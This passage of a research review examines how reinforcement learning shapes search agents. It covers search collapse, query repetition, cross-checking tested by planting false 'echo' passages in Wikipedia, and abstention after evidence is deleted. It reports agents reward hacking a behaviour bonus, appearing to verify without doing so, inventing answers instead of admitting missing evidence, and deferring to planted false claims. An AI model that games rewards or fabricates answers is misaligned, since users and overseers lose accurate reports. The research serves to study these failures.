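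Deng and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first measured how often the first search of a wrong rollout retrieved the same documents as the first search of a correct one. The share started low and reached about 60% by step 140, so as the agent's first search improves, more of the searches it is penalized for are good ones. They also took questions with both correct and wrong rollouts, applied a single update for each question separately, and measured how the probability of the correct rollouts changed. Late in training, between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct rollouts less probable for more than half of the questions.

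Wu and colleagues checked every search in the failed rollouts and counted it as probably correct if all the documents it returned also appeared in successful rollouts for the same question. On the 7B model, 44% of the penalized steps met this test, with more of them in the early rounds. The test is generous, since successful rollouts can also retrieve useless documents. They also found that negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. Because advantages sum to zero across the rollouts in a group, the imbalance must come from how the total weights them, for example by length. They hypothesize that the model repeatedly learns what to avoid, including well-formed sentences that happened to end in a wrong answer, and gets too little positive reinforcement to keep its language coherent.

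Both groups propose a remedy based on their diagnosis. Deng and colleagues add a penalty that applies only when the probability of an action falls, and only to the tokens responsible. Wu and colleagues shrink the penalty on a search in proportion to the share of its documents that successful rollouts also found. If a search had an advantage of −0.5 and successful rollouts also found two of its three documents, its advantage would become −0.17. Wu and colleagues also scale up the positive advantages on the final answer to match the negative ones.

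Each remedy prevented collapse on the 7B model in Wu and colleagues' comparison. Average F1 was 49.2 for plain Search-R1, 54.7 with Deng and colleagues' penalty and 56.7 with Wu and colleagues' method. The penalty's gain of about 11% is much smaller than the 37% that Deng and colleagues reported for a 7B model, although the training data and the metric differ. The penalty also produced no usable model on Qwen2.5-3B. The remedies' success supports the diagnoses but doesn't prove them, because almost anything that keeps the model from changing too fast might help.

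Neither paper explains search collapse. Punishing good searches in failed rollouts could make an agent search less, but it did not in Deng and colleagues' runs.

### Repeated data and early checkpoints

Part of the instability comes from showing the model the same questions too often. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7B model with four methods for about 700 steps each, varying only the number of different questions: 9,000 used five times each, 15,000 used three times, or 45,000 used once. With the two smaller sets, at least one method collapsed in the second half of training. With 45,000 questions, the curves for Search-R1 and one other method were smooth. However, the best versions of the agents scored about the same in all three settings.

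In a related test, they collected more rollouts before each series of updates, so the later updates used rollouts from an increasingly outdated version of the model. Qwen3-8B generally did worse as the batches grew, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was largely unaffected. They suggest that repeated questions and outdated rollouts both do harm because the training signal no longer matches the current model.

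Most of their runs performed best in the first half of training and then got worse. Sun and colleagues' collapsing system also peaked early, at step 200 of 500, when it was still searching on almost every question. Sun and colleagues tested that variant at step 500, but they chose the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) for their main comparison by validation score. The variant's 17.8% therefore reflects the damage done by the collapse. If they had chosen its checkpoint by validation score too, the agent would still have searched, and the gap would probably have been much smaller.

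If researchers publish the best checkpoint from the middle of a run, the end of the training curve doesn't show how many searches the published agent makes.

### Whether the extra searches help

A rise in search calls doesn't show that the extra searches improve the answers. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) compares Search-R1 with a method that discourages unnecessary searches, using the same 3B model on Natural Questions. Search-R1's average rose from about 1.5 calls to more than 2.5. The other agent's average fell to about 0.9, but that agent improved faster and finished with a higher exact-match score. Most Natural Questions items need only a single fact, so one good search is often enough. The result might differ on questions with several hops.

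In DeepDiver's training, reward and search calls rose together. Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that more intensive searching improves performance, but two quantities that both increase during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Their results also include a counterexample, since the cold start halved Pangu's searching and raised its accuracy by ten points. Sun and colleagues' systems show no simple relation between searches and scores either. One with 2.86 searches per question scored 36.1%, another with 4.45 scored 34.6%, and the best one used 5.39.

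Shi and colleagues also gave 25 of their questions to people, who answered 11 correctly with an average of 6.2 queries. DeepDiver answered 10 correctly with an average of 10.7. The sample is too small to rank the two on accuracy, but the agent needed more queries to reach a similar score.

Counts from different papers are also hard to compare. DeepDiver made 10.7 queries in 2.7 rounds, so counting queries gives a figure about four times as high as counting rounds. DeepResearcher's count includes visits to web pages. *SIGHT* (2026) reports fewer total tool calls during training than Search-R1, partly because its rollouts branch from a shared beginning and don't each repeat the early searches. This makes training more efficient, but it doesn't mean that the agent searches less on any given question.

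Rollout length is no better a guide to what the agent is doing. Zheng and colleagues suggest that DeepResearcher's rollouts kept growing because the agent was double-checking and refining its answers, and they give an example of it checking. But length alone doesn't show whether the agent was checking its answers or repeating searches.

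## What the queries themselves show

An agent that makes more search calls may have learned to search better or only to search more. The queries and the documents they return can help show which. Researchers have compared trained agents' queries with those an untrained model would write, counted repeated and malformed queries, and classified how each query differs from the one before it.

### Replaying searches with an untrained model

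The most direct comparison is a replay test by Zhao and colleagues, in which the untrained model writes the next query from a trained agent's history. They trained Qwen3-8B separately with four methods. Search-R1 uses only the final reward, while GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO also assign credit to individual steps. They then ran each agent on 2,000 multi-hop questions held out of training.

The table compares the two models' queries by evidence recall, measured here for each query separately, and by how much their results overlap with those of earlier queries.

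| Training method | Recall, trained | Recall, untrained | Overlap, trained | Overlap, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 37.2% | 41.7% | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| GiGPO | 49.6% | 40.0% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| IGPO | 43.1% | 43.6% | 40.2% | 36.0% |
| Tree-GRPO | 39.8% | 42.6% | 26.5% | 8.7% |

Three of the four agents had lower recall than the untrained model had from the same position, although IGPO's half-point difference may be noise. Only GiGPO raised recall, and only Search-R1 reduced overlap.

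Better queries did not lead to better answers either. The GiGPO agent had by far the highest recall per query, but its exact match of 63.5% was slightly below the Search-R1 agent's 64.0%. The IGPO agent scored highest, at 66.1%, although its queries were redundant and it searched the most, an average of three times per question.

When the untrained model continued the IGPO agent's searches, 36% of its results were repeats too, so most of the IGPO agent's overlap probably comes from searching again when there is little left to find. The Tree-GRPO agent's overlap was three times the untrained model's, which suggests that the queries it learned to write are the cause.

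Lower recall per query does not always mean worse searching. If a question needs documents A and B, an agent that finds A with one query and B with the next averages 50% recall, the same as an agent that finds A twice. Only the first agent has all the evidence. The recall figures seem to count repeats, since the IGPO agent's three queries at 43% each add up to 129% of the needed documents.

This could explain Search-R1's apparent decline. If each query returns three passages and a question needs two documents, an extra 3.7 points of overlap can raise recall by as much as 5.5 points, which is more than the untrained model's 4.5-point lead. The Search-R1 agent may have been better at searching for each missing fact only once. Measuring recall over whole rollouts, with each document counted once, would show whether the decline is real.

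The questions come from the same sets as the training data, which should favour the trained agents. But the replay tests only the wording of queries, since the trained agent decides when to search. The untrained model might have stopped too early if it had made that decision itself, and the test does not measure this. The untrained model also had an explicit instruction to write a query using the information collected so far, while the trained agent had to choose between searching and answering. The test does not follow up the untrained model's queries, so it can't show whether they would have led to more correct answers.

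### Search faults

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked agents trained with exact match as the only reward for three plain mistakes: answering without searching, repeating a query, and making an invalid search, such as a malformed call or a blank query. On the seven usual question sets, 23.4% of the rollouts from a 3B agent had at least one.

The retrieved text contained a reference answer in 43% of the 3B agent's faulty rollouts, compared with 64% of its other rollouts. For a 7B agent, the figures were 37% and 68%. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a faulty rollout, which includes rollouts without a search, and those retrieve nothing. Hard questions may also cause both repeated queries and failure.

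The faults could explain only a small part of the 3B agent's failures. If its faulty rollouts had succeeded as often as the rest, its success rate at retrieving the answer would have risen from 59.5% to about 64.5%. Two thirds of its retrieval failures, and four fifths of the 7B agent's, happened in rollouts with none of the three faults.

The paper reports that the 3B agent's exact-match score was 19.8% in faulty rollouts and 52.0% in the others. These figures imply an overall score of 44.5%, but the paper gives 36.0% for the same agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give no fault count for the untrained models, so training may have introduced the faults or failed to remove them.

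The proposed remedy, DeSA, trains searching and answering separately. In the search stage, a rollout earns a reward of 1 if the retrieved text contains a reference answer, regardless of what the agent answers. In the answer stage, the agent is rewarded when its answer exactly matches a reference answer. The table shows the results for the 3B agent.

| Training | Faulty rollouts | Answer in retrieved text | Exact match |
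|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA, after the search stage | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| DeSA, after the answer stage | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

In Wang and colleagues' results, the fault rate halved during the answer stage, when exact match was the only reward. An outcome reward can apparently improve searching if the agent already searches reasonably well, which qualifies their argument that a reward for the final answer doesn't teach an agent to search effectively. The answer stage also raised exact match by 11 points but retrieval success by only two, so most of the gain in exact match came from turning evidence into an acceptable answer.

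An agent can have fewer faults and still search less well. In one variant of the search stage, Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.2 from the reward of any faulty rollout. The fault rate after that stage fell to 5.1%, but after about 40 steps the agent retrieved the answer less often than the agent trained without the penalty. After the answer stage, its average exact match over the seven sets was 0.347, against 0.363 without the penalty. Training on both rewards at once, with equal weight, gave 0.350.

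The search stage also has to end before answers get worse. Exact match peaked after about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly, although retrieval kept improving. This stage didn't reward correct answers, so training did not preserve the agent's ability to produce them.

### More distinct queries

The fault count includes only exact repeats. The number of unique queries, which excludes exact repeats, gives a rough idea of how many different things an agent tries. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* introduces SARL, a training method that increased this number.

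After the agent answers, the same model reviews the rollout in a separate context. It lists the facts the question requires, checks whether the agent looked for each one, and judges whether the search is complete. If not, the agent receives the review, continues searching and answers again. Each review after the first multiplies the reward for the final answer by 0.8, which encourages the agent to search thoroughly before its first answer. A separate term rewards a correct answer after a review and heavily penalizes changing a correct answer to a wrong one. The trained agent works without reviews.

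During training, the average number of unique queries per question rose above six, and recall also rose. Under AutoRefine and ReSeek, two earlier methods in which the agent comments on its results while it searches, the number of unique queries fell. The two declines seem to have different causes. The AutoRefine agent had largely stopped searching, averaging less than one search per question on every multi-hop and deep-research test set. The ReSeek agent averaged between 8.5 and 21.9 searches on the same sets, so it was probably repeating queries.

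The content of the reviews mattered, not only the extra opportunities to search. When the researchers replaced the reviews with random verdicts of complete or incomplete, the average validation score at the end of training was 41.2, compared with 55.5 for SARL. The random verdicts also lacked a list of required facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the accurate verdicts or the lists helped more.

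The growth in unique queries is not emergent by the standard used here, because the agent receives reviews during training with instructions to look for what it missed. The reward itself has no term for unique queries.

A unique query may also find nothing new. In one rollout, the SARL agent had to find the birth date of the mother of Emilie Hegh Arntzen, a Norwegian handball player. After learning that the mother is Hanne Hegh, the agent searched for who she is and then for when she was born. Both queries are unique, but a single biographical article could answer them. On HotpotQA, whose questions link two facts, the SARL agent averaged 7.9 searches, versus 3.2 for a Search-R1 agent with the same limit of 32 turns. It also answered more questions correctly (61% versus 48%), but without an overlap rate it is hard to tell how many of the extra searches were useful.

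### Parallel queries

An agent can also send several queries in one turn. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 1.7B agent with a search tool that accepts up to three queries at a time. Some of the training questions compare several people or things. One asks which of four rulers was youngest when they first took the throne. The agent can look up the rulers in any order, whereas in the perfume question it must identify the singer before searching for her birthplace.

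On comparison questions, the agent took fewer turns and sent more queries per turn than on questions that require a chain of searches. It was rewarded only for its final answer, not for searching in parallel. This change in how the agent organizes its queries is an improvement, but counting search calls wouldn't show it. Parallel searching has a drawback on chained questions, because a query can't use the results of another query sent in the same turn.

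It is less clear that reinforcement learning produced this behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, the agent was trained on 6,300 successful rollouts from GPT-4.1-mini, a larger model using the same tool, and it may have copied parallel searching from them. Coelho and colleagues compare types of questions, not the agent before and after reinforcement learning.

### How agents reword their queries

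Two studies of query logs examine how agents change their queries from one search to the next. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for research, between June and December 2025. They grouped the requests into sessions by client, time and similarity of meaning. A language model then classified about 339,000 steps from one query to the next. The last column of the table gives the documents that both consecutive queries returned as a share of all the documents that either returned.

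| Change from the previous query | Share of steps | Shared results |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to a related aspect | 37.1% | 7.4% |
| Repeats or rephrases | 32.2% | 78.2% |
| Narrows | 21.8% | 22.6% |
| Broadens | 9.0% | 23.5% |

The agents narrowed their queries more than twice as often as they broadened them, and nearly half the time they broadened a query, they narrowed it again in the next step. This habit can hurt a search when the query contains a wrong assumption, since adding conditions won't remove it. Rephrasing helped little, because it mostly returned the same documents.

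Repetition was most common in sessions for finding simple facts, where its share rose to 42.7% by the ninth step. In sessions for comparison or analysis, only 18% of steps were repetitions, and 48% moved to a related aspect.

Ning and colleagues also checked whether new words in the queries had appeared in documents retrieved earlier in the session. On average, 54% of them had. The figure was 78% when the agent narrowed its query and 21% when it repeated or rephrased it. This is consistent with agents using what they read to refine their searches. But some of those words may have come from the user's original question, which the log does not contain, and common words will appear in many documents by chance.

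The way the sessions were built may exaggerate how rarely the agents change direction, because an abrupt change can look like the start of a new session and so not count as a step. Training traffic could also inflate the repetition figure. Coelho and colleagues used DeepResearchGym to train their agent, and other groups may have done the same during the months the log covers. GRPO runs several rollouts of each question, so similar queries from separate rollouts could look like one agent repeating itself. Ning and colleagues removed extreme bursts of repetition, but some of this traffic may remain.

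For *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) ran the agents themselves, so they didn't have to reconstruct sessions. They recorded every query from two Search-R1 agents, with 3B and 7B parameters, and a 3B AutoRefine agent. The 7B agent added or removed words mainly in its early searches. Later it alternated between substantially different queries and exact copies of earlier ones. From the third iteration, it also began to submit the same query twice in a row. A better retrieval pipeline made little difference to these patterns.

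The 7B agent returned to old queries less often on HotpotQA, which supplied some of its training questions, than on unfamiliar question sets. Pezzuti and colleagues suggest that its ways of rewording queries may generalize poorly, so it goes back to old queries when the rewordings fail.

However, fewer rollouts reach the later iterations. The 7B agent averaged between 2.5 and 2.9 searches per question on HotpotQA, depending on the retrieval pipeline, so the data on its later searches come from only some of the questions, probably the harder ones. The same problem affects the ninth step in the DeepResearchGym log. Repetition can appear to grow over a session only because the easier sessions have already ended.

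Exact repetition was also fairly rare overall. On a set of open-ended research questions, Pezzuti and colleagues found a rate of 5% for agents and 12% for people. Near-duplicates were much more common. By one measure, queries for the same question shared 83% of their words on average.

Trained agents can differ greatly in how often they search, even when the training method has the same name. The 3B Search-R1 agent in Pezzuti and colleagues' study made fewer than 300 searches over 7,405 HotpotQA questions. Wang and colleagues' 3B agent, also trained with exact match, searched in at least three quarters of its rollouts. The studies used different starting models, training algorithms and ways of running the agents, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

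Neither log isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The DeepResearchGym log doesn't record which models sent the requests, and some of them may have had no search training. Pezzuti and colleagues knew which models they were running but did not run untrained versions for comparison. An untrained model might repeat itself just as often. To find out, researchers would need to give the trained and untrained versions the same questions and search tool, then compare their complete rollouts as well as individual queries.

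## Cross-checking, tested by planting false claims

Query logs don't show whether an agent would notice that a page is wrong. The usual training questions rarely test this either, because the first passage that states an answer is usually right. Some papers use example rollouts to support the claim that trained agents cross-check their answers. Others count how often agents check, or plant a false claim in the corpus and count how often agents repeat it.

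### Chosen examples

DeepResearcher is a 7B agent that Zheng and colleagues trained on the live web. In one rollout, it finds the right answer with its first tool call, then makes further calls to verify it before committing. Zheng and colleagues list cross-validation among the behaviours that emerged from training, although their reward had no term for it.

Like Search-R1's perfume example, this single rollout is weak evidence of a habit. Zheng and colleagues chose it as one of four cases to illustrate four behaviours, so it doesn't show how often the agent checks its answers, and they show no matching rollouts from the untrained model. Even if training had made checking slightly rarer, say from 28% of rollouts to 25%, the trained agent would still produce plenty of good examples.

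### How often trained agents check

Those two percentages are close to a real result. In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), a different group from the one behind Search-R1, had a language model read rollouts and mark whether each one contained certain behaviours. Information verification means confirming results across several sources and citing evidence in the reasoning. Authority evaluation means noticing conflicts between results and judging which source is more credible. Error recovery means noticing and correcting an earlier mistake. The group measured all three in Qwen3-1.7B before and after reinforcement learning, on three sets of difficult questions.

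| Behaviour | Before training | Reward for right answers only | With a bonus for the behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information verification | 28.3% | 25.2% | 67.3% |
| Authority evaluation | 18.1% | 9.8% | 50.8% |
| Error recovery | 39.7% | 11.2% | 86.5% |

With the ordinary reward, accuracy on one of the three sets, WebWalkerQA, rose from 15.3% to 26.1% while all three behaviours became rarer, so the agent evidently improved in some other way. Error recovery may have fallen partly because the agent made fewer mistakes that needed correcting.

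The bonus added 0.1 to the reward for each different behaviour in a rollout. It made the behaviours far more common, but the agent did worse on GAIA, another of the sets, scoring 7.8%. The paper gives both 11.7% and 16.3% for the agent trained without the bonus. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong suspect reward hacking, in which the agent appears to check its work without really doing so. GRPO may have contributed because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives the bonus as much weight as a right answer when every rollout for a question is wrong.

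*KARL* (2026) describes a larger agent, trained from the open model GLM 4.5 Air. One analysis covers 87 BrowseComp-Plus questions for which the model retrieved every needed document at all three stages, before training, after one round of reinforcement learning and after two. The average number of searches fell from 91 to 52 and then to 32, while accuracy rose from 53% to 64% and then to 71%. Most of these searches came after the agent had retrieved everything it needed. Some were probably checks, but the agent may have made others because it didn't recognise the answer in the documents it had, so the drop in searches doesn't show how much less it checked.

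The KARL researchers also sorted rollouts on 230 questions into six types. The largest group for the trained agent was "Explore then Commit", which means searching broadly and then answering without cross-checking. This was also the largest group for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. This sorting slightly understates checking, because a rollout counted as verified only if the agent ran at least two verification searches after first proposing an answer. The automatic labels also agreed with human ones only about 75% of the time. The paper includes a rollout in which KARL finds the right answer at step 7 and then makes more than ten further searches, so an agent that usually answers without checking can still produce an example much like DeepResearcher's.

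Many agents answer before finding even one adequate source. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) labels the evidence at each turn as clear or unclear and as sufficient or insufficient. An agent should answer only when the evidence is both clear and sufficient. According to *DoGBench* (2026), which cites that paper's results, search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of rollouts. Some of those answers may have been right anyway, from memory or a good guess.

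### Planting echoes in Wikipedia

In their work on EchoSpec, Yang and colleagues tested what happens when the first answer an agent finds is wrong. The agent could make at most four searches of the 2018 Wikipedia corpus, and the E5 retriever returned three passages per query. The 1,114 multi-hop questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and the primary evidence for each was known.

For each question, a language model wrote short passages, called echoes, that assert the same false answer in different words and offer no support for it. The researchers added one, three or eight echoes to the corpus and left the primary evidence in place. They then measured deference, which is the share of an agent's correct answers on the clean corpus that changed to the planted answer.

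One question asks when the architect William Flannery's employer entered the publishing business. Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, whose Wikipedia article gives the year as 1887, while the echoes give 1890. The Search-R1 agent searched once for Flannery's employer, received three echoes and answered 1890 without ever looking up Hearst.

A single echo overturned 29–48% of previously correct answers, and eight echoes overturned 58–66%. These ranges cover Search-R1 and untrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models were not more resistant. Under eight echoes, the 32B model deferred on 63% of its questions and the 7B model on 61%.

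The researchers also planted true echoes, which were the same passages with the right answer substituted. Eight true echoes raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, while eight false ones lowered it to 5–9%. Search-R1 made 2.49 searches per question on the clean corpus and about 1.9 with either kind of echo. It stopped early when passages stated an answer, right or wrong. This fits the theoretical prediction that exact-match training on a clean corpus seldom rewards checking an answer.

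It is less certain that reinforcement learning made the agents more gullible. Search-R1 deferred four to five points more than the 7B model it started from, and Yang and colleagues conclude that training amplifies deference. But the two agents had answered only about 295 and 200 questions correctly on the clean corpus, so chance alone could easily produce a gap this size. Only the untrained model was allowed to abstain in that comparison, though this doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Search-R1 still deferred more, 66.0% to 60.1%, when both were allowed to.

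Exact-match training on the researchers' own questions gave mixed results. With eight echoes, it raised deference from 62.5% to 71.5% for a 3B Qwen model and from 58.8% to 67.7% for the 7B version, but lowered it from 70.0% to 66.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a single echo, the trained 7B Qwen agent deferred less than the untrained one (35% versus 42%). There is stronger evidence that this training fails to teach resistance to repeated claims than that it makes agents worse.

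### Why eight echoes mislead more than one

An agent might be swayed by the number of echoes, or it might never see the evidence against them. To tell these apart, Yang and colleagues split the rollouts by whether the agent had retrieved the primary evidence. The table covers questions that each 7B agent had answered correctly on the clean corpus.

| | Untrained, 1 echo | Untrained, 8 echoes | Exact-match training, 1 echo | Exact-match training, 8 echoes |
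|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the primary evidence | 52.6% | 20.1% | 72.0% | 31.2% |
| Deferred after reaching it | 39.2% | 30.8% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| Deferred without reaching it | 52.2% | 69.7% | 56.8% | 81.9% |

With eight echoes, far fewer agents reached the evidence than with one, but those that did resisted the echoes about as well. The echoes closely match the question, so they take up the top three results. They also state an answer, so the agent often stops after one or two searches. On a multi-hop question, finding the article with the primary evidence often requires searching for an intermediate name, such as Hearst's, and the agent stops before doing so.

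Much of the increase in deference comes from reaching the evidence less often. With eight echoes, the exact-match agent's overall deference is 0.312 × 33.7% + 0.688 × 81.9%, or about 67%. If it had still reached the evidence 72% of the time, the same calculation would give 47%. That is still above the 35% it showed with a single echo, mainly because agents that miss the evidence follow eight echoes more readily than one.

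This comparison doesn't prove that showing an agent the evidence would protect it. The agents that kept searching may already have doubted the echoes or may have had easier questions. In a more direct test, Yang and colleagues made Search-R1 search at least three times before answering. The share of all rollouts that reached the evidence rose from 14.0% to 29.5%, but deference fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%.

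The content of the extra searches helps explain this. One question was who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile. The right answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the echoes name Tim Hanseroth, his twin and bandmate. After reading the echoes, Search-R1 searched for "Tim Hanseroth", found that he does write songs for Carlile, and gave his name. That query could only find support for the planted answer, though a count of checks might well include it. The EchoSpec agent instead identified the performer and then looked up the song.

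Extra searches can also fail when nobody has planted false claims. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined systems that check claims against a fixed collection of evidence. The first search missed part of the available evidence for 19 of the Wikipedia claims, but follow-up searches completed the evidence for at most three claims in any dataset.

### Training agents to search past the echoes

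EchoSpec's training has two stages. In the first, a 32B model generates example rollouts using a note that names the articles leading to the answer. It needs the note because otherwise it follows eight echoes as often as the smaller models do. The researchers keep rollouts in which the model reaches the primary evidence and answers correctly, along with some in which it rightly abstains after the evidence has been deleted. They also require the model to have seen each article's name, in the question or in a retrieved passage, before searching for it. They then remove the note and train the smaller model on 3,582 of these rollouts.

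The second stage is reinforcement learning on altered corpora. Some contain false echoes and others contain true ones. In others, the primary evidence is duplicated, changed to give a different answer, or deleted. Because true and false echoes use the same wording, the agent can't earn rewards just by distrusting a certain style or a large number of copies. The reward penalizes wrong answers and adds 0.3 for retrieving the primary evidence and up to 0.15 for retrieving the articles that lead to it. The search tool hides passages that the agent has already seen.

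The table compares versions of the 7B agent. Reach is lower than in the previous table because it covers all questions, including those the agent got wrong on the clean corpus.

| Training | Deference, 1 echo | Deference, 8 echoes | Reach, 8 echoes | Correct, 8 echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Exact match | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| EchoSpec, second stage only | 45.4% | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% |
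| EchoSpec, first stage only | 20.8% | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% |
| EchoSpec, both stages | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |

The full method gave similar results with the 3B Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B, with deference under eight echoes ending at 29–31% for all three models. The agents kept this resistance with retrievers they had not trained on. Reinforcement learning strengthened the agents' tendency to search past echoes, but it achieved nothing without the example rollouts. The bonus for reaching evidence mattered much less. A run without it ended at 29.1%, and it made a modest difference only when the example rollouts came from the 7B model itself (51.5% with the bonus, 56.0% without).

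Reaching the evidence more often explains only part of the improvement. After reaching it, the 7B EchoSpec agent deferred on 6% of questions in one half of the test and 13% in the other, compared with 34% for the exact-match agent. It also deferred less when it missed the evidence, partly because it sometimes abstained. The published figures imply that it reached the evidence on 40–50% of the questions it had answered correctly on the clean corpus. An agent that reached the evidence that often but believed the echoes as readily as the exact-match agent would still defer about 60% of the time. Most of the drop to 29% therefore comes from how the agent treats a bare claim, which fits the weak effect of forced searches.

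This caution lowers accuracy when the echoes are right. With eight true echoes in the corpus, the EchoSpec agent answered about 44% of the questions correctly, while Search-R1 answered between 51% and 63%, depending on the half of the test. Another option is to filter the search results with TrustRAG, an existing method that groups similar passages and discards suspicious clusters. It reduced the untrained model's deference under eight echoes to 22.8%, lower than EchoSpec's. It worked less well against one or three echoes, and accuracy under eight echoes was still only 9.4%, because removing the echoes doesn't retrieve the missing evidence. Using EchoSpec and TrustRAG together reduced deference to 12.8%.

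### Artificial claims, short searches and small models

Yang and colleagues' echoes are artificial, and EchoSpec's success depends partly on which language model wrote them. The 7B agent deferred on 19% of questions when the echoes came from the model that had written its training echoes, and on 39% when they came from a different one. The test also makes repetition uninformative by design. On the real web, a claim that many pages repeat may well be more likely to be true, so trusting it is not always a mistake. Deference rates on this deliberately misleading corpus therefore don't predict how often agents would be wrong in ordinary use.

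The limit of four searches seems to matter less. With a limit of eight, Search-R1 still stopped after about two searches when the corpus contained eight echoes, and it deferred on 66% of questions. Giving it five passages per query instead of three didn't help either. Returning only three results from a corpus with eight echoes does favour the echoes, but these agents stopped searching long before they reached the limit.

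Planted claims also mislead larger models. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested two open-source research systems, each with three language models, and one commercial system. It found that the systems could adopt false conclusions from credible-looking material and repeat them in their final reports. Defences applied before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

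*DRNOISE* (2026) gives agents 100 tasks that require working out an answer from several records, such as finding the supplier that had a valid safety certificate and made all its March deliveries on time. Two separate chains of records lead to the answer, but no single document states it. *DRNOISE* then adds one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer. Four strong models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, switched to the wrong answer on 73–98% of the tasks they had previously solved. The tests don't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether training caused this.

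GPT-5.4 behaved much like the small agents. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of tasks on which it retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45% to 16%. When the researchers gave it all the records directly, along with the false document, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly. Missing evidence was therefore a large part of the problem, as in the echo experiment, but not all of it. In two of the three rollouts the researchers examined closely, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it.

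The source of the false claim made some difference. Of the tasks GPT-5.4 had solved, it deferred to the claim on 84% when it appeared in a trade publication, 83% when it appeared in an official audit report and 54% when it appeared in hedged language in an anonymous forum post.

Instructions helped GPT-5.4 more than they helped the small models. With the false document present, a general instruction to verify the evidence raised its score from 12 to 28 tasks out of 100, and instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 64 or 67. Those more specific instructions nearly describe the trap, so they show that the model can check when told what to look for, not that it would do so unprompted. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the untrained 7B model's deference was 61% with a defensive prompt, slightly higher than without one.

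## Admitting missing evidence, tested by deleting it

A planted claim leaves the right answer somewhere in the corpus. If the answer isn't there, a good agent searches properly and then tells the user it found nothing. Zheng and colleagues report that their DeepResearcher agent learned to do this on the live web. They list honesty among the behaviours that emerged from training and show a rollout in which the agent recognizes it hasn't found the answer and declines to give one.

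This rollout shows the agent declining to answer but, like DeepResearcher's example of checking, it doesn't show how often the behavior occurs or whether training made it more common. It also doesn't show that the evidence was missing, since nobody can check every page on the web. DeepResearcher's test questions all have reference answers, so the agent may have failed to find an answer that existed.

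The reward gives little reason to expect more honesty, since a refusal scores about 0 on token F1 and a wrong guess can earn partial credit. Zheng and colleagues point out that the usual metrics give no credit for honest refusals.

### Deleting the evidence

In their work on EchoSpec, Yang and colleagues measured how often agents abstain when the evidence is missing from the corpus. For each question, they searched the corpus using the question, the answer with the article title, and the evidence passage itself. They hid any related passage that gave the answer, and repeated the search and removal for up to four rounds, until none of the top 30 results contained the answer. If the answer still appeared after that, they dropped the question. The prompt allowed the agent to abstain, and they also counted phrases such as "insufficient information" as abstentions.

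The untrained Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. After at most 100 steps of training with the Search-R1 recipe, the rate was between 3% and 14% in three runs with different random seeds. In the main comparison of 1,114 questions, the trained 7B agent abstained on only 1.4%. The 3B version's rate fell from 36.3% to 5.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate, which was already low, fell from 5.0% to 2.8%. *BAPO* (2026) also reports that search agents trained by reinforcement learning almost never say "I don't know".

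Some of the answers may have been right, because the model may still remember facts from the deleted passages. But memory can't explain most of the drop, because the deletion test uses questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which the untrained 7B model seldom answers correctly without searching.

The untrained model's 47% abstention rate had little to do with the missing evidence. Every model in this part of the study abstained only 5 to 10 points more often with the evidence deleted than with it intact, so the untrained model must also have abstained on roughly 40% of questions that the corpus could answer.

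Part of the reason is that the untrained 7B model searched badly. Deleting a passage changes nothing for an agent that would never have retrieved it. The model answered only 17–19% of the questions correctly on the intact corpus, so it probably found the evidence for a minority of them. Even if it had noticed every missing passage, its abstention rate might have risen by only 15 or 20 points.

These results don't contradict DeepResearcher's example. An agent that abstains on 1.4% of 1,114 questions still abstains about 16 times, and a paper could use any of those refusals to illustrate honesty. The set-ups also differ in their rewards, prompts, corpora and search limits. Searching the live web may expose an agent to more failed searches, but DeepResearcher's reward gave no credit for admitting them. Yang and colleagues did not test DeepResearcher, so its abstention rate might be higher than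 their agents', but one example is not enough to call its honesty emergent.

### Noticing, searching enough and saying so

An abstention rate measures three abilities at once, and an agent can have one without the others. The agent has to notice that its results don't support an answer, search enough to be fairly confident that nothing better is available, and then say that the evidence is missing instead of guessing.

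When the evidence for Colin Kaepernick's preferred childhood nickname was missing, Search-R1 sent three variants of the same query, then hedged without declining to answer. It seems to have noticed the gap, but it searched poorly, and the test counted its answer as wrong. The agent trained with exact match on Yang and colleagues' questions invented a nickname. The EchoSpec agent looked up Kaepernick, his biography and his nickname, found that none of the passages contained the fact, and abstained.

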